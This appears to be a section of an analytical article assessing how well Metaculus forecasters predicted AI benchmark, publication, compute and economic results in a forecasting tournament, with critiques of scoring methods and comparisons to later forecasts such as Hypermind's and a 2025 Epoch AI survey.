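The table counts the results that fell below, within and above the middle half of the forecast. For WikiText-103, where a lower perplexity is better, "below" means less progress than forecast.

| Category | Questions | Mean log score | Below | Within | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 11 | 1.11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Publications | 6 | 1.22 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Compute | 3 | −2.45 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
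| Economic | 4 | 1.77 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 24 | 0.80 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Almost all of the benchmark average comes from WikiText-103 and WikiSQL. The other nine benchmark forecasts average 0.04, about what a flat forecast would have scored. That is low given how close the forecasts often were in absolute terms. The Cityscapes median, for example, was within one percentage point of the result, but the forecast scored −0.39 because its curve was so narrow.

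The forecast ranges look about right overall, since 11 of the 24 results fell in the middle half of the range and a well-calibrated forecaster would expect 12. The count would be 13 if it included WikiText-103 and WikiSQL, which Prieto's data list at the 50th percentile even though both results lie just outside the quartiles. The extremes look worse, since four results were at or above the 95th percentile, where about one would be expected. All four were on vision benchmarks.

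All seven results above the middle half were also benchmarks. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, each result would have had a 25% chance of being above the middle half, and the chance of seven or more out of 11 being there would have been about 0.8%.

The 0.8% figure overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. Six of the seven high results were in vision, where one better model can set records on several tests at once, and an index of image benchmarks will tend to rise when its components do. In the extreme case, the seven vision questions would count as one, leaving two high results out of five, which has a 37% chance of happening by luck. The actual probability is between 0.8% and 37%, and probably not very near either end. The evidence is also weaker because the benchmarks stand out only after looking at four categories, any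 of which could have missed in either direction.

### Prieto's analysis of all three rounds

Prieto's analysis, published in July 2023, covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June of that year. For each question, Prieto took the Metaculus prediction when forecasting closed and found the percentile at which the true answer fell. On questions where a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the percentile, so that a high percentile always meant the forecasters had underestimated progress.

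If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Prieto compared them with an even spread using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether data fit a given distribution, and found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions together. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain this. Because the errors went in opposite directions, they largely offset each other in the pooled test.

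Splitting Prieto's percentiles by round shows where the benchmark result comes from. An unbiased forecaster would average about 50 in every cell.

| Category | Average percentile, Round 1 | Later rounds | All 69 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 77 | 56 | 63 |
| Publications | 34 | 17 | 23 |
| Compute | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Economic | 52 | 28 | 37 |

Forecasters underestimated benchmark results mainly in Round 1. In the later rounds, 8 of 21 benchmark results were above the forecast's 75th percentile. A calibrated forecaster would see at least that many about 13% of the time, even if the questions were independent. The 95% confidence interval for the benchmark average over all three rounds is about 52 to 74, which barely excludes 50.

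The later average of 56 is probably too low. It includes three questions (two on Montezuma's Revenge and one on WikiSQL) where the record did not change and the answer was at the bottom of the allowed range. Prieto's data give these a percentile of zero, although the forecasts had put a lot of probability near that point and earned high log scores. Prieto warns in the notes on the questions that the figures are partly an artefact. Without these three questions, the average is 65.

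The evidence that forecasters overestimated is more consistent for publications. None of the tournament's 17 publication results was above the 53rd percentile of its forecast, and the errors grew in the later rounds. These questions are also correlated, because several count papers in overlapping periods and a general slowdown in posting would affect them all.

When forecasts were too optimistic, 14 results were below the 10th percentile and 24 were between the 10th and the 50th. This contradicts Prieto's claim that such results were more likely to be below the 10th percentile, though 14 is still twice as many as expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Only one of the 14, the price of graphics cards, was in Round 1.

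### Horizon and crowd size

Prieto fitted a regression of log score on forecast horizon and found no relationship, with or without controlling for question category. However, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day, which is too wide to rule out a large effect. Typical horizons in the first and third rounds differ by about 550 days, and over that span the interval allows a change of up to 1.1 points in either direction, which is more than the average score.

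The late resolutions in Round 1 also make some of Prieto's horizons too long. Grouping the questions by round avoids this. The mean log scores are 0.80 for the first round, 0.56 for the second and 0.73 for the third, so there is still no steady decline. The later two averages are as sensitive to extreme scores as the one for Round 1. The second round includes another very bad graphics-card forecast, which scored −5.67, and a Montezuma's Revenge forecast that scored 6.82.

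Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters or more predictions. Prieto suggests that every question already had enough forecasters (at least 26) that extra ones added little.

### Was 0.7 a poor score?

The mean log score over all 69 questions was 0.701, and about 70% of the scores were positive. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17 at the time. Prieto concluded that the tournament forecasts "narrowly" beat chance and were worse than usual for the site despite the prize money. Besides weak engagement, Prieto suggested harder questions as a possible explanation.

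Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, replied with an example in the comments on Prieto's post. The total of two dice has 11 possible values, so a flat forecast gives each a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. The correct forecast gives less than that to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, which together come up a third of the time. The correct forecast would therefore beat the flat one on only two throws out of three, slightly less often than Metaculus did in the tournament. Its mean log score would be only about 0.19, because the total is hard to predict.

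The example shows that a low score can result from an unpredictable question or from a range that was already narrow. If Metaculus had doubled the width of a question's range and the forecast had stayed the same, the score would have risen by 1. Comparing 0.701 with 2.17 therefore partly compares how wide people set the ranges. Prieto accepted that a better baseline should replace the flat one where it exists, but had assumed that none was available for these questions.

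Mühlbacher also objected that many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. When a question stays open until shortly before the answer is known, forecasters can use nearly all the relevant news in their final forecast. Mühlbacher thought it would be fairer to average each forecast's score over the time the question was open, though the results would probably be similar overall. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. It matters less for Round 1, whose questions closed about four months before the date they asked about.

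In a separate analysis, Metaculus rated the site's AI forecasts more favourably. It used the continuous ranked probability score, which gives credit for probability placed near the right answer as well as exactly on it. On 88 numerical questions about AI, the Community prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, against 0.172 for a flat forecast (lower is better). Some of the questions came from the "Forecasting AI Progress" category, so they probably overlap a good deal with the tournament's. If so, much of the disagreement about "narrowly" beating chance is over how to score the same forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score is arguably more useful to someone who wants to know roughly where a benchmark will be, while the log score is better at exposing misplaced confidence.

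Prieto graded the Metaculus prediction, but the Metaculus analysis found that the Community prediction did better on the AI questions by both scores. Mühlbacher explained that the community was overconfident on the questions with the worst scores, and that the Metaculus prediction added to this by "extremising", or making the combined forecast more confident. The crowd's own forecasts may therefore have been somewhat better than 0.701 suggests.

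### Whether the benchmark finding is a real bias

Prieto suggested the results might mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it gets and its effects on the world lag behind. But Prieto doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI progress, and noted that most of the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Open Philanthropy (2023) republished the analysis with Prieto's warnings that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results and that the conclusions were not the organisation's own.

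Mühlbacher asked how likely the benchmark finding was to be a statistical artefact, and whether Prieto expected it to recur on a similar number of new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but did not think this meant the underestimation would continue, since forecasters might have learned from the experience or progress might slow. Prieto was less confident about the biases in the other categories, which had fewer questions, and thought the rise in graphics-card prices was temporary.

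Earlier Metaculus questions on AI show no sign of the same bias. In *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon (2021) examined 16 numerical questions. Eight results showed faster progress or less safety than forecast, and eight showed the opposite. Only two of the 16 fell in the middle half of the forecast, a far worse record than in Round 1. Dillon used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, when less was known, so some of the difference is to be expected. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen in time, and 11 did. Dillon considered this only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, because AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together.

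Yes-or-no forecasts on AI looked especially poor in Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023). It reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the Community prediction, close to the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Metaculus replied that this covered only some of its AI questions, and that the score for all 64 was 0.207. Neither figure directly measures Round 1's accuracy, because its resolved questions all asked for numbers.

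Prieto compared the tournament with a smaller series of Metaculus AI questions from 2019–2020, answered by a mix of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Their mean log score on numerical questions was 1.766, well above the tournament's, and Prieto found no evidence of bias. But only 11 numerical questions had resolved, and as in Round 1, a few extreme scores could account for much of the gap. The ranges on the earlier questions may also have been wider.

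### Later forecasts of benchmarks

Forecasters elsewhere soon made much larger errors in the same direction. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that Metaculus's July 2022 forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, were both reasonably close to the June 2023 results. The MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's predicted range, although Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but they suggest that Metaculus would not necessarily repeat its Round 1 error.

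People with strong forecasting records also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined predictions from 2022 about three language benchmarks and about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier contests) had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

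Forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Subject | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
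| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |

The respondents overestimated one benchmark result, were very close on two and underestimated two. Most worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much less likely than a general forecasting crowd to predict no change. Even so, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. In the 2021 tournament, the economic forecasts were, if anything, too high.
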